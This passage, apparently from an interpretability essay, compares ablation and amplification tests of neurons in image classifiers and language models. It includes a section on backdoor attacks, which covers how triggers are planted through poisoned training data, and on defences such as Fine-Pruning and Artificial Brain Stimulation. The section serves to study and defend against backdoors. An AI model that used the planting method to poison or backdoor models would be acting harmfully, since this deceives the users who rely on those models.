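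Finally, the network may be so easy to disturb that changing almost anything makes it worse. Changing matched random control units will then do about as much harm as changing the chosen units, so we can learn little from the result about the chosen units in particular.

### Neither matters

The easiest checks need no new intervention. The experimenter can look at whether the unit was active at all, whether effects of opposite sign cancelled across photos, and whether another class's logit changed. For example, changing a stripes channel might have no effect on the horse or tiger logits but a large effect on the pedestrian crossing logit.

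If the unit was silent, the next step is to search a larger collection for images that activate it and run both tests on those. If it was active, it may be one of several units that supply the same information to a saturated layer, as in the capped sum. Removing all of those units at once will show whether it is.

Even after all these checks, a unit may play a role in classifying images that nobody has tried. Security researchers have studied networks deliberately built to contain such units.

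### Backdoors: a disagreement with a known cause

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a network during training. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) describe the usual case in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. The attacker adds training images that contain a particular pattern, called the trigger, and in many attacks labels them with a target class of the attacker's choice. The trained network classifies ordinary images about as well as one without a backdoor, but it assigns images with the trigger to the target class.

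Backdoored networks are useful for checking the diagnosis above because researchers who plant a trigger know which images should activate the units responsible. In the simplest case, a single unit activates only when the trigger is present.

| Images | Remove the unit | Double the unit | Fix the unit at the level the trigger produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No change | No change | Prediction becomes the target class |
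| With the trigger | Correct prediction returns | Prediction is already the target class | Prediction is already the target class |

The same unit can give three of the four results. On clean images, it seems not to matter when it is removed or doubled. If it is boosted by fixing it at a high value instead, only boosting seems to matter. On triggered images, only removal changes the prediction. Each result is correct for the conditions it was measured under. Without triggered images, only activating the unit directly reveals its role.

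### Fine-Pruning removes units that are silent on clean images

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) removed units to defend a network against a backdoor. They ran the backdoored network on clean validation data, recorded the average activation of every unit in the last convolutional layer, and removed units one at a time, starting with the least active. They stopped once accuracy on clean data dropped by more than 4%.

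The removals fell into roughly three phases. At first, removing units changed nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated them. Only triggered inputs activated the next units, and removing these disabled the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy. Finally, removing units that the network needed for ordinary inputs lowered clean accuracy.

| Network | Trigger | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal |
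|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A particular pair of sunglasses | 99% | 0% |
| Spoken digit recognition | A noise pattern | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic sign recognition | A Post-It note on the sign | 98% | 35% |

The second phase is a practical example of the "other images" test. Removing the same units has a large effect on triggered inputs but none on clean ones. A defender who doesn't know the trigger sees only the clean results, and so can't tell when the backdoor is gone.

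A unit's silence on clean images is also only weak evidence that it belongs to the backdoor. The attacks' success rate fell sharply only after the defence had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's units, so many of the silent units probably had nothing to do with the backdoor. Removing them all works as a defence, but a researcher who wants to identify the responsible units can't assume that every silent unit is one of them.

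The remaining 35% success on traffic signs suggests that removing units in this order missed part of the backdoor, perhaps because clean signs also activated some of its units. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg combined removal with fine-tuning, a short round of retraining on clean data, to defend against attackers who anticipate removal. In some cases the combination reduced attack success to 0% while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.4%. Retraining also changes the other units, so this result doesn't measure what the removed units contributed.

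Whether a channel counts as silent also depends on how the experimenter summarizes its grid. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* that a backdoor shows up more clearly in the largest value of a channel's grid than in measures of the overall size of its values. If a small trigger raises one position of a 7 × 7 grid to 10 and leaves the other 48 at zero, the average is only about 0.2. Experimenters checking for dormancy should therefore record the peak as well as the average.

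### Artificial Brain Stimulation activates one neuron at a time

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) is a four-step method for detecting backdoors by boosting neurons on clean images. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) took the idea from experiments that stimulate the brain with electric currents. The method needs as few as one clean image per class and no knowledge of the trigger.

1. Sweep one neuron. ABS runs the network on a clean image, keeps the other neurons in the layer at their normal values and sets the chosen neuron to many different values.
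2. Record every class's output. This gives a response curve for each class, with the neuron's activation on the horizontal axis instead of λ, so the method also works on silent neurons. Computing every straight segment of these curves exactly takes hours in a large network, so ABS samples the curve and adds more points wherever three neighbouring samples don't lie on a line.
3. Pick candidates. For each class, ABS finds how far the neuron can raise the output above its normal value on each image from another class, and keeps the smallest of these increases. It then subtracts the second-best class's increase from the best one's.
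4. Reconstruct the trigger. For each of the top ten candidates, ABS searches for a small image pattern that strongly activates the neuron and changes the other neurons in its layer as little as possible. It stamps the pattern on other clean images and counts how many the network now assigns to the suspected target class.

The scoring rule in step 3 favours neurons that push every image towards the same class. A neuron that raises "airplane" by at least 12 on every image and the next class by 3 scores 9. A neuron that raises "deer" by 15 and "horse" by 14 scores only 1. It probably detects something that both animals share. Using the smallest increase across images also excludes neurons that work on some images but not others.

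In an illustration by Liu, Lee and colleagues, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a normal image. The output for "car" peaks sharply when the activation is near 70, so the neuron becomes a candidate. The reconstructed pattern raises the activation from 20 to 70 and the "car" output from 0.1 to 1.2, which changes the prediction. A test that only zeroed and doubled the activation could miss this neuron, because it would sample the curve only at 0, 20 and 40, and the peak is narrow and lies at λ = 3.5.

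### What the stimulation tests found

Liu, Lee and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks across seven designs and six datasets. In the networks the team trained on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, the patterns reconstructed from backdoored networks redirected 90% to 100% of the test images. For each design and dataset, the most successful pattern from a clean network redirected between 33% and 80%. The lowest rate for any backdoored network was 77%, for a traffic sign detector, but the pattern from the corresponding clean network redirected only 5%.

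They also compared ABS with Neural Cleanse, a method that searches for a small trigger for each class without examining individual neurons. On networks with pixel triggers, they report that the patterns ABS reconstructed redirected an average of 95% to 100% of images. With the same single image per class, Neural Cleanse found the right target class in 0% to 33% of backdoored networks where it finished running. These figures aren't fully comparable because the first is a share of images and the second is a share of networks.

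The candidates that failed step 4 had raised a class's output when ABS stimulated them directly, but image patterns usually couldn't activate them as strongly. In one CIFAR-10 design, the reconstructed patterns increased the activation of confirmed backdoor neurons by about 102 times its original value, compared with at most 7.6 times for the rejected candidates. So a strong response to direct stimulation doesn't show that any image can activate the neuron enough to produce the same effect.

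In a backdoored network for handwritten digits, for example, a backdoor neuron and an ordinary neuron had similar response curves, and both became candidates. Across all the researchers' images, including triggered ones, the ordinary neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8, a level at which it didn't have the effect that had made it a candidate. The backdoor neuron reached 10.4. An upper limit on activation based on these images would correctly reject the ordinary neuron's effect.

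But an upper limit set at a percentile of clean-image activations could reject both neurons, including the one that controls the output, because a backdoor depends on something those images lack. Step 4 avoids this problem by searching for an image that can produce the activation. The same search could help with ordinary classifiers whenever boosting a neuron affects the output but removing it doesn't.

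Finding such an image doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. In some clean CIFAR-10 networks, ABS reconstructed patterns that looked like antlers and made the networks classify most images as deer. Most deer photos in the dataset show antlers, so the networks had learned to rely on them. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) proposes distinguishing planted triggers from natural features by comparing two directions. With a planted trigger, a pattern that turns the original class into the target class is easy to find, but a pattern that does the reverse is hard to find. Natural features don't have this asymmetry.

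Liu, Lee and colleagues also scanned 30 networks from a public collection without knowing whether any had backdoors. The reconstructed pattern made one age classifier label 88.1% of test images "25–32", while the other 14 age classifiers scored between 11% and 57%. They considered this network suspicious, "or at least faulty". A gender classifier scored 85.9%, but several similar networks scored nearly as high, so its score was much weaker evidence of a backdoor.

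### Can one neuron carry a backdoor?

ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron is enough to raise the target class's score. In the networks that Liu, Lee and colleagues tested, it found two to eight backdoor neurons on average, depending on the design and dataset. In their experience, any one of these was enough to reconstruct a working trigger. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) re-tested ABS in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* and concluded that the assumption rarely holds.

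If a backdoor is spread across many neurons, removing or stimulating each one alone may have very little effect. The experimenter would then find no neuron that matters on either test, even though the backdoor exists. Only interventions on groups of neurons could reveal it, and searching through groups takes far more computation.

Some newer defences therefore disturb many neurons together. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* reports that when the researchers changed neurons in the most damaging way they could find, backdoored networks failed more easily than clean ones and tended to predict the target class on clean images. The method then removes the neurons most sensitive to such changes.

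The relevant neurons are much easier to identify when researchers have the trigger, because they can run the network on the same images with and without it and compare the activations. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes this difference as the ideal measure, but a defender usually has only clean data. The paper finds that recent methods for clean data have limited success in identifying the neurons whose activations change most. Its own method estimates these changes by searching for the smallest disturbance that makes the network assign clean images to a given class.

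This comparison is also a limited guide to a neuron's role. A neuron's activation can change a lot when the trigger appears even if the neuron doesn't affect the output, just as a neuron can respond to zebras without helping the network recognize them. Removing the neuron on triggered images and activating it on clean ones would test its influence in both directions.

### Losing the old answer is easier than producing a new one

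Removal and boosting can also differ in how specific their effects are. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, found a large difference of this kind in the language model Gemma-2-2B, using features from a transcoder, an extra network similar to a sparse autoencoder.

For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". To make it answer "Sacramento", they suppressed features related to Dallas, Austin and Texas, and amplified features related to a Californian city, California and Sacramento. They ran similar swaps for authors of books, founders of companies and painters. For each swap, they built controls by randomly drawing the same number of features in each layer from outside the groups of related features. The table shows how often the original answer was displaced and how often the desired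 answer appeared.

| Subject | Chosen features: original suppressed | Chosen features: target appears | Random features: original suppressed | Random features: target appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 92.8% | 31.4% | 83.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 64.4% | 6.7% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Products | 64.4% | 23.5% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 4.4% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

Random features suppressed the original answer in 74% to 88% of cases, and in three of the four subjects they did so more often than the chosen features. But they almost never produced the target. An experimenter who recorded only the loss of the original answer would have concluded that the random features mattered at least as much as the chosen ones.

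Birardi and Paulo explain that almost any large enough disturbance can displace an answer, but a particular new answer appears only if the amplified features carry information about it. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate removal from boosting, because every run did both. The random features may have suppressed "Austin" because the researchers amplified some of them by a factor of 20. The researchers' suppression also reversed each feature's contribution instead of removing it, because adding −2 times the normal contribution leaves −1 times the original.

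The amplification was often too strong. When the researchers searched for a better strength and chose the best combination of features for each swap, the success rate for US states rose from 31.4% to 72.8%. Random controls reached only 0.7%, even with a search over strengths. Most successful swaps used factors near 2.4 or 6.9. In one group of swaps involving Tulsa, reducing the factor from 20 to 5 made 37 of 42 failed swaps succeed. A boost that appears to have no effect may therefore have been too strong, which is another reason to test a range of strengths before concluding that only removal matters.

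### Would the same difference appear in image classifiers?

An image classifier also chooses the answer with the highest score, so some of the same asymmetry should follow from the number of classes. The prediction "horse" is lost if any other class scores higher, but "zebra" is predicted only if it scores higher than every other class. Suppose a random disturbance changes the prediction on 80% of horse photos and spreads the errors evenly over the other classes. With 1,000 classes, "zebra" would be predicted on only 0.08% of the photos. With ten classes, it would be predicted on 8.9%. With two classes, every lost "horse" would become a "zebra", so the asymmetry would vanish.

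The difference could appear even when A = B for every unit and every logit, as with pooled channels that feed directly into a linear output layer. The prediction depends on how all the logits compare, so displacing the top class can still be easier than moving a chosen class to the top. Low specificity therefore doesn't imply a curved response.

The effect may be weaker in some classifiers. When Zhou and colleagues removed small random sets of units from a scene classifier, accuracy on a class hardly changed, so random removal doesn't always change the classifier's answer. Birardi and Paulo, by contrast, intervened on many features at much greater strengths. Errors in a disturbed classifier may also concentrate in a few classes. In a backdoored network, they may concentrate in the target class, so even an unspecific disturbance could seem to promote that class.

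The image-classifier experiments that both removed and boosted units mostly reported accuracy or shifts in the image vector, which don't distinguish losing one class from gaining another. A direct test would use horse photos and compare removing units that support "horse", boosting units that support "zebra", and doing both. Each intervention would need its own matched random controls, because random removal and random boosting may do different amounts of damage. The experimenter would count how often the prediction stops being "horse" and how often it becomes "zebra", and record both logits. If boosting random units changes the prediction from "horse" as often as boosting the chosen units does, but rarely produces "zebra", only the zebra count is evidence that the chosen units carry information about zebras.

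## Does passing both tests show that a neuron is the true mechanism?

Suppose removing a stripes channel lowers the zebra logit, doubling it raises the logit by a similar amount, and the other classes barely change. These results support the claim that the channel's activity influences the zebra logit on the photos tested, but not that the channel is how the network recognizes zebras. A mechanism is the whole series of steps that leads from the pixels to "zebra". The channel could be a small part of it, do several unrelated jobs, or respond to something other than stripes.

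### Why two agreeing tests are better than one

A removal test can mislead if other parts of the network compensate or if zero is an unnatural activation for the neuron. A boosting test can mislead because of saturation or unnaturally high activations. An intervention that only disrupts the network should lower the correct class's score whether it removes activity or adds it. If removal lowers the score and boosting raises it, disruption is a poor explanation, especially if only one class out of 1,000 changes.

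Boosting also separates two roles that look the same under removal. In *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, an essay on genes and neurons, Anderson and Sternberg (2019) call these roles permissive and instructive, and illustrate them with a car's fuel and accelerator. The car doesn't move without fuel, but a full tank makes it no faster than half a tank. Pressing the accelerator does make it faster. Fuel-like and accelerator-like units both have a positive A, but B is near zero for the fuel-like unit and positive for the accelerator-like one. The distinction depends on the starting level, because an accelerator that is already fully pressed also has a B of zero.

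However, agreement between the two tests is not always independent evidence. If the response curve is straight, as it is for pooled channels that feed directly into a linear output layer, a unit that passes the first test is certain to pass the second. The tests also usually share the same photos, choice of unit and label for that unit, so a mistake in any of these affects both.

### A part is not the whole mechanism

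Suppose the zebra logit equals the smaller of two signals, stripes at 1 and horse shape at 3. As in the joint-requirement circuit, stripes pass both tests, but horse shape fails the boosting test because it is already the larger signal. The logit depends on both signals, so an experimenter who looked only for units that pass both tests would miss half of the mechanism.

If the experimenter keeps the stripes signal and sets the horse-shape signal to zero, the logit falls to 0, so this preservation test shows that the stripes signal isn't sufficient by itself. Preservation is a stricter test of sufficiency than amplification because doubling a unit leaves all the others running, and they can supply whatever it lacks. Preservation removes those other units and keeps the chosen ones at their normal strength. But removing most of a layer creates a state that no photo produces, so a success is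 more informative than a failure, which may result from that disruption rather than from the absence of another necessary unit.

CODEC, short for contribution decomposition, is a method for finding groups of channels that can pass such a test. Melander and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50 in four steps:

1. Estimate contributions. For each of 50,000 validation photos, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much every position in every channel raised or lowered the network's top logit. Adding up the positions gives one number per channel and photo.
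2. Keep the positive contributions, which support the network's answer.
3. Find groups. A sparse autoencoder learned to rebuild each photo's contributions from a few "modes". A mode is a list of channel weights, with high weights for channels that tend to push up the answer together.
4. Match modes to classes. For each class, they looked for the mode whose strength on a photo best predicted whether the photo belonged to that class. Only this step used the class labels.

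Contributions can differ sharply from activations, since a very active channel may lower the logit. At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the logit at some positions also tended to lower it strongly at others. Removal tests can miss these opposing effects because A measures only the net effect. A channel that adds 5 to the logit at some positions and subtracts 4.8 at others has a net contribution of only 0.2, even though both effects are large.

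For the black widow class, Melander and colleagues selected the most heavily weighted channels from the two best-matching modes. Removing 2% of the channels (about 20 in a block with 1,024) greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network still recognized black widows but almost nothing else.

They repeated both tests with classes sampled from all 1,000, and compared CODEC's modes with modes learned the same way from activations. Eliminating a class took fewer removals when channels were chosen by contribution rather than activation, and choosing by contribution also worked better in the preservation test. Removal became much more specific between blocks 6 and 7 of the network. The method also worked for dogs as a whole, which are not a single ImageNet class. Removing the channels in all the dog-related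 modes in late blocks eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs, while keeping only those channels preserved that ability and reduced accuracy on everything else to near zero.

Part of CODEC's advantage in the removal test is built in, because a contribution estimates how much the output would lose from a removal. The researchers also took their test photos from the validation set they had used to find the modes, which may have inflated the results for both methods.

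In the preservation tests, the reduced network may score well on a class because it gives that label to too many photos. A network that labeled every photo "black widow" would score 100% on black widows and 0% on all other classes. Accuracy for each class can't distinguish this from real recognition, so the test should also measure how often the reduced network labels other photos "black widow". The ski-resort test by Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how well the network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes, where giving the same answer every time scores only 50%.

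CODEC was less effective in the vision transformer ViT-B. Melander and colleagues treated each hidden element as a channel and summed its contributions over all patches. Removal was most specific in the running total that the skip connections carry from block to block. In the deeper half of the network, removing the elements of this total that were chosen by activation harmed other classes more than the target class. The elements that responded most to a class apparently hindered its recognition. In the attention layers, the specific effect of CODEC's selection reached only about half its possible maximum, even in the last few layers. The researchers suspect that summing over patches, which suits CNNs, does not match how transformers organize information.

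They did not boost any channels, so nobody knows whether the black widow channels would also pass an amplification test. Their results do show that the pair of tests does not identify the partners a unit needs. A defender of the tests can reply that they were never meant to find the whole mechanism. A unit that passes both is somewhere on the path to the output, and knowing that may be enough to edit a model. Anderson and Sternberg similarly describe tests of necessity and sufficiency as "a critical first step, not a solution".

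### One neuron can do several jobs

Even a unit that strongly influences a class may not be a natural part of the mechanism. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied the hidden units of CLIP's vision transformers. Each unit's direct contribution to the final image vector is almost the same for every photo. Most of the units' useful influence passes through later attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each gather information from the image patches differently.

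Gandelsman and colleagues call this route the second-order effect. For each patch, they multiply the neuron's activation by the attention that a later head pays to the patch and by a fixed direction that the network's weights determine. They add the results over all patches and all heads in later layers.

They then compared two ways of removing all the neurons in one late layer of CLIP ViT-B-32. Replacing the neurons' activations with averages left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3%, while replacing only their second-order effects with averages lowered it to 29.6%. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for the missing activity. An ordinary removal test, like the first method, measures how the network performs without the neurons' normal signals. It can understate a neuron's usual role because it doesn't measure how much of the network's normal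 answer passed through that neuron, as the second method does.

Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of photos. If a neuron raises a logit by 1 on 2% of photos and does nothing on the rest, its average effect is 0.02. So an experimenter needs to find the photos that a neuron affects before either test can reveal much.

Those photos often show unrelated things. The researchers described each neuron's direction as a combination of captions or common words. The top descriptions for neuron 2914 included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a yacht and a cabriolet (a convertible car). Suppose an experimenter tests this neuron only on photos of convertibles, and the convertible score falls when the neuron is removed and rises when it is doubled. Both measurements would be correct, but "convertible neuron" would be a misleading name. The experimenter could catch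 the mistake by recording the scores of all classes, including yachts.

Gandelsman and colleagues used such overlaps to fool CLIP. In one case, they tried to make it classify dogs as deer. They selected 100 neurons that affected whether CLIP chose "dog" or "deer", found other concepts that those neurons promoted, and used a text-to-image model to generate pictures of dogs together with some of those concepts. CLIP labelled an average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures as deer, compared with 0.3 when the method started from random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, 5.3 to 8.0 pictures out of 100 fooled CLIP. The overlaps therefore affect CLIP's decisions, although the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one neuron.

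### One concept can involve many neurons

In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) look for concepts spread over several layers. For a given photo, they start with channels whose activation is in the top 1% across all photos. They set a channel to zero and measure how much the activation of channels in the next layer drops. They link two channels if this drop is large and if many of the photos that most activate one also activate the other. They repeat this layer by layer to build a circuit. One photo of a scoreboard yielded 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

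To check the circuits, they removed every channel in them and compared the effect with removing the same number of channels at random or from outside the circuits. The table gives the average logit over 100 ImageNet photos.

| Network | Intact | Circuit removed | Random channels removed | Outside channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
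| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

Removing the circuits lowered the logit by about 8.6 on average, compared with about 2.4 for random channels. This difference may arise partly because the circuits start from unusually active channels, and the controls matched only the number of channels. Removing an equal number of channels outside the circuits had little effect, but many other outside channels were left in place, so this result does not establish Kwon and colleagues' conclusion that the circuits can do the task independently. A preservation test would remove all the outside channels.

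In one example, Kwon and colleagues zeroed and doubled the same neurons in ResNet-50, which had mistaken a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball. They found the photo's circuits in the last block and measured how zeroing or doubling each one changed the schipperke logit. Among the removals, zeroing a circuit related to soccer balls raised the logit most, and among the boosts, doubling a circuit related to schipperkes did. A nearly linear response would produce this pattern, since removing a circuit that lowers the correct class's logit and strengthening one that raises it both increase that logit. But this is a single photo, and the two highlighted results concern different circuits.

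When a mechanism is spread across many neurons, single-neuron results can still be correct, but they support narrower conclusions. For example, a channel in the soccer-ball circuit can lower the schipperke logit even if only the circuit as a whole represents the concept of a soccer ball.

### A pathway that the network doesn't normally use

If concepts are spread over many neurons, researchers can test directions across neurons instead, although changing the activity along a direction can affect the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this for language models in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They used activation patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda did, but copied only the part of the activity along a chosen direction.

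A toy network with three hidden units shows how this can happen. The input x produces activations of x, 0 and x in units H1, H2 and H3. The output is

0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3 = x

The network passes its input through H3. H1 tracks the input but doesn't affect the output. H2 could affect the output, but it is always inactive. Activity along the direction that combines H1 and H2 in equal parts tracks the input because of H1, and changing that activity changes the output because of H2.

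This direction passes both the removal and boosting tests. With an input of 1, scaling the activity along it gives the following values.

| Activity along the direction | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubled | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

So A = B = 1, as for H3. The two tests can't distinguish the route that carries the signal from a mixture of an ignored unit and a silent one. Checking the individual activations can, because H2 is zero for every possible input but becomes nonzero under both interventions.

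Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion and reported it in GPT-2. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the toy network contains several copies of the input, two of which cancel out. Activity in the mixed direction adds x to the output, and activity in the opposite mixture (H1 minus H2) subtracts it. Intervening on one reveals a real part of the network that the other normally hides. Makelov and colleagues had considered this view but found it implausible for real models, because it would require a cancelling pair in nearly every small network between two communicating parts of a transformer.

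Wu and colleagues also criticize the check that Makelov and colleagues used to detect illusions. The check splits a direction into a part that affects the next layer and a part that doesn't, then patches only the first part. If most of the effect disappears, the direction is suspect. But H3, which both sides accept as genuine, fails this check. Copying H3's activity from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. Copying only the part that affects the next layer raises it only to 1.8.

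They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. In one task, the model must predict which of two people receives a bottle of milk. GPT-2 normally solves 91.6% of such problems, but the patches in the suspect layers changed the answer as intended in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had relied instead on how far the patches moved the difference between the two names' logits.

The dispute is partly about whether two pathways that always cancel belong to the mechanism, but the practical lesson for removal and boosting tests is clearer. Scaling one unit at a time gives the right answer in the toy network, since H1 and H2 have A = B = 0 and only H3 passes. The problem arises when an experimenter scales a direction, as in tests of sparse features such as those in SALVE. Makelov and colleagues don't reject such tests. They also found a direction in GPT-2 that appeared genuine, and supported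 this with further experiments on how the model computed and used it.

### Does the neuron detect what its label claims?

Neither test checks whether a neuron's label is correct. If the "stripes" channel actually responds to high-contrast edges, correcting its label won't change how much removing or doubling it affects the zebra logit. Bocini's InterpScore includes a check on the concept but averages it with causal impact, so a high score on one can offset a low score on the other.

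In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) check neuron labels by making new pictures. Their method, SIEVE, first selects neurons that respond much more strongly to some photos than to a typical one. For each neuron, it takes the 20 photos that activate it most, crops them to the active region and groups similar crops. CLIP then chooses labels for each group from a list of concepts.

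SIEVE verifies a label by generating pictures of the concept with a text-to-image model and running them through the classifier. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the real photos. About 1% of real photos pass this threshold. Two labels for one neuron in ResNet-18 both came from photos that strongly activated it, but the activation rate was 98% for pictures of a "curly dense coat" and only 26% for pictures of "small round beards".

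In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier labelling method. The comparison favours SIEVE because SIEVE discards labels that score below its initial average and averages only the rest. Without this verification step, SIEVE scored 72.87%, which is a fairer measure of how well it proposes labels.

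The check also depends on how realistic the generated pictures are. SIEVE's average rate was 75.45% for a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, which the image generator reproduced poorly, and 84.40% for one trained on ordinary scene photos. A low rate can therefore result from bad pictures rather than a wrong label.

A high activation rate doesn't prove that a label is right either. If a neuron responds to all curly coats, pictures of poodles will activate it reliably, but "poodle" would be too narrow a label. The generated pictures may also contain something else that activates the neuron, such as a dog's face. An experimenter could test this with pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept, for example the same dog with a curly coat and with a smooth one.

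Ji and colleagues also combined a label with a removal test. Neuron 39 in ResNet-50 responded mainly to cats' eyes, and removing it mostly lowered accuracy on cats and related animals. The label explains why accuracy fell on those classes, and the removal shows that the classifier uses the neuron. Strengthening the neuron on photos of other animals should also raise the logits of the cat classes, which a boosting test could check.

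If a channel labeled "stripes" actually detects something else, that invalidates the explanation that "the network recognized the zebra by its stripes". The ablation and amplification results still hold, because the channel influences the zebra logit whatever it detects.

### The dispute over "necessary and sufficient" in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued about similar claims for decades. In 2018, Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara proposed that biologists stop calling genes and neurons "necessary and sufficient". Anderson and Sternberg recount that the Yoshiharas' objection comes from formal logic, where the phrase means that two descriptions are equivalent. For example, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, because every square has these properties and no other polygon does. Experiments on a neuron can't establish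 this kind of equivalence, because other neurons may also produce the behaviour, and the neuron may fail to produce it under other conditions. The Yoshiharas preferred the terms "indispensable" and "inducing".

They also thought that very few neurons deserve the stronger description. According to The Neurocritic's blog post *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018), they counted only three "command neurons", which trigger a whole behaviour, that met the strict criteria: one in the lobster, one in the sea slug *Aplysia* and one in the fruit fly.

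Anderson and Sternberg reply that biologists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments, one that blocks a gene or neuron and one that activates it. They add that nobody who uses the phrase this way believes the gene would work alone in a test tube, and they see little benefit in replacing it with synonyms.

Gomez-Marin (2017), in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, raises a deeper objection, which changing the terminology would not answer. If activating a circuit makes a cat chase a mouse, the experiment shows that activating it was enough in that laboratory, with the rest of the cat intact. It doesn't show what else the chase requires or why it happens. Gomez-Marin writes that "to intervene is not to explain" and argues that building a model that produces the behaviour would provide more insight. A later commentary in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site,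 also recommends modelling the whole process, but describes lesions and stimulation as useful for building such models.

Image classifiers show the same dependence on conditions, since A and B can change from photo to photo. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, a review of memory research, gives a similar example from the dentate gyrus, a brain region involved in memory. Several studies had argued that retrieving memories doesn't require it, yet activating it can be enough for retrieval. The review concludes that a region can be unnecessary under one set of conditions and still be important.

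Classifiers avoid some of the difficulties. An experimenter can rerun the same photo with nothing else changed, record every unit and inspect every weight, so the fuller account that Gomez-Marin asks for is possible in principle.

Another problem from animal experiments applies to classifiers only when experimenters intervene on groups of neurons. Anderson and Sternberg agree with the Yoshiharas that inhibiting and activating the same population may work through different neurons within it. Suppose a group contains one unit with A = 1 and B = 0 and another with A = 0 and B = 1, and their effects add up. The group passes both tests although neither unit does. This could have happened in the vision transformers where Wang and colleagues zeroed and doubled 12 or 24 neurons together. Anderson and Sternberg note that the ambiguity disappears only if both experiments manipulate the same single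 neuron, which is rarely possible in animals. In a classifier, running both tests on single neurons takes two extra runs of the network per neuron.
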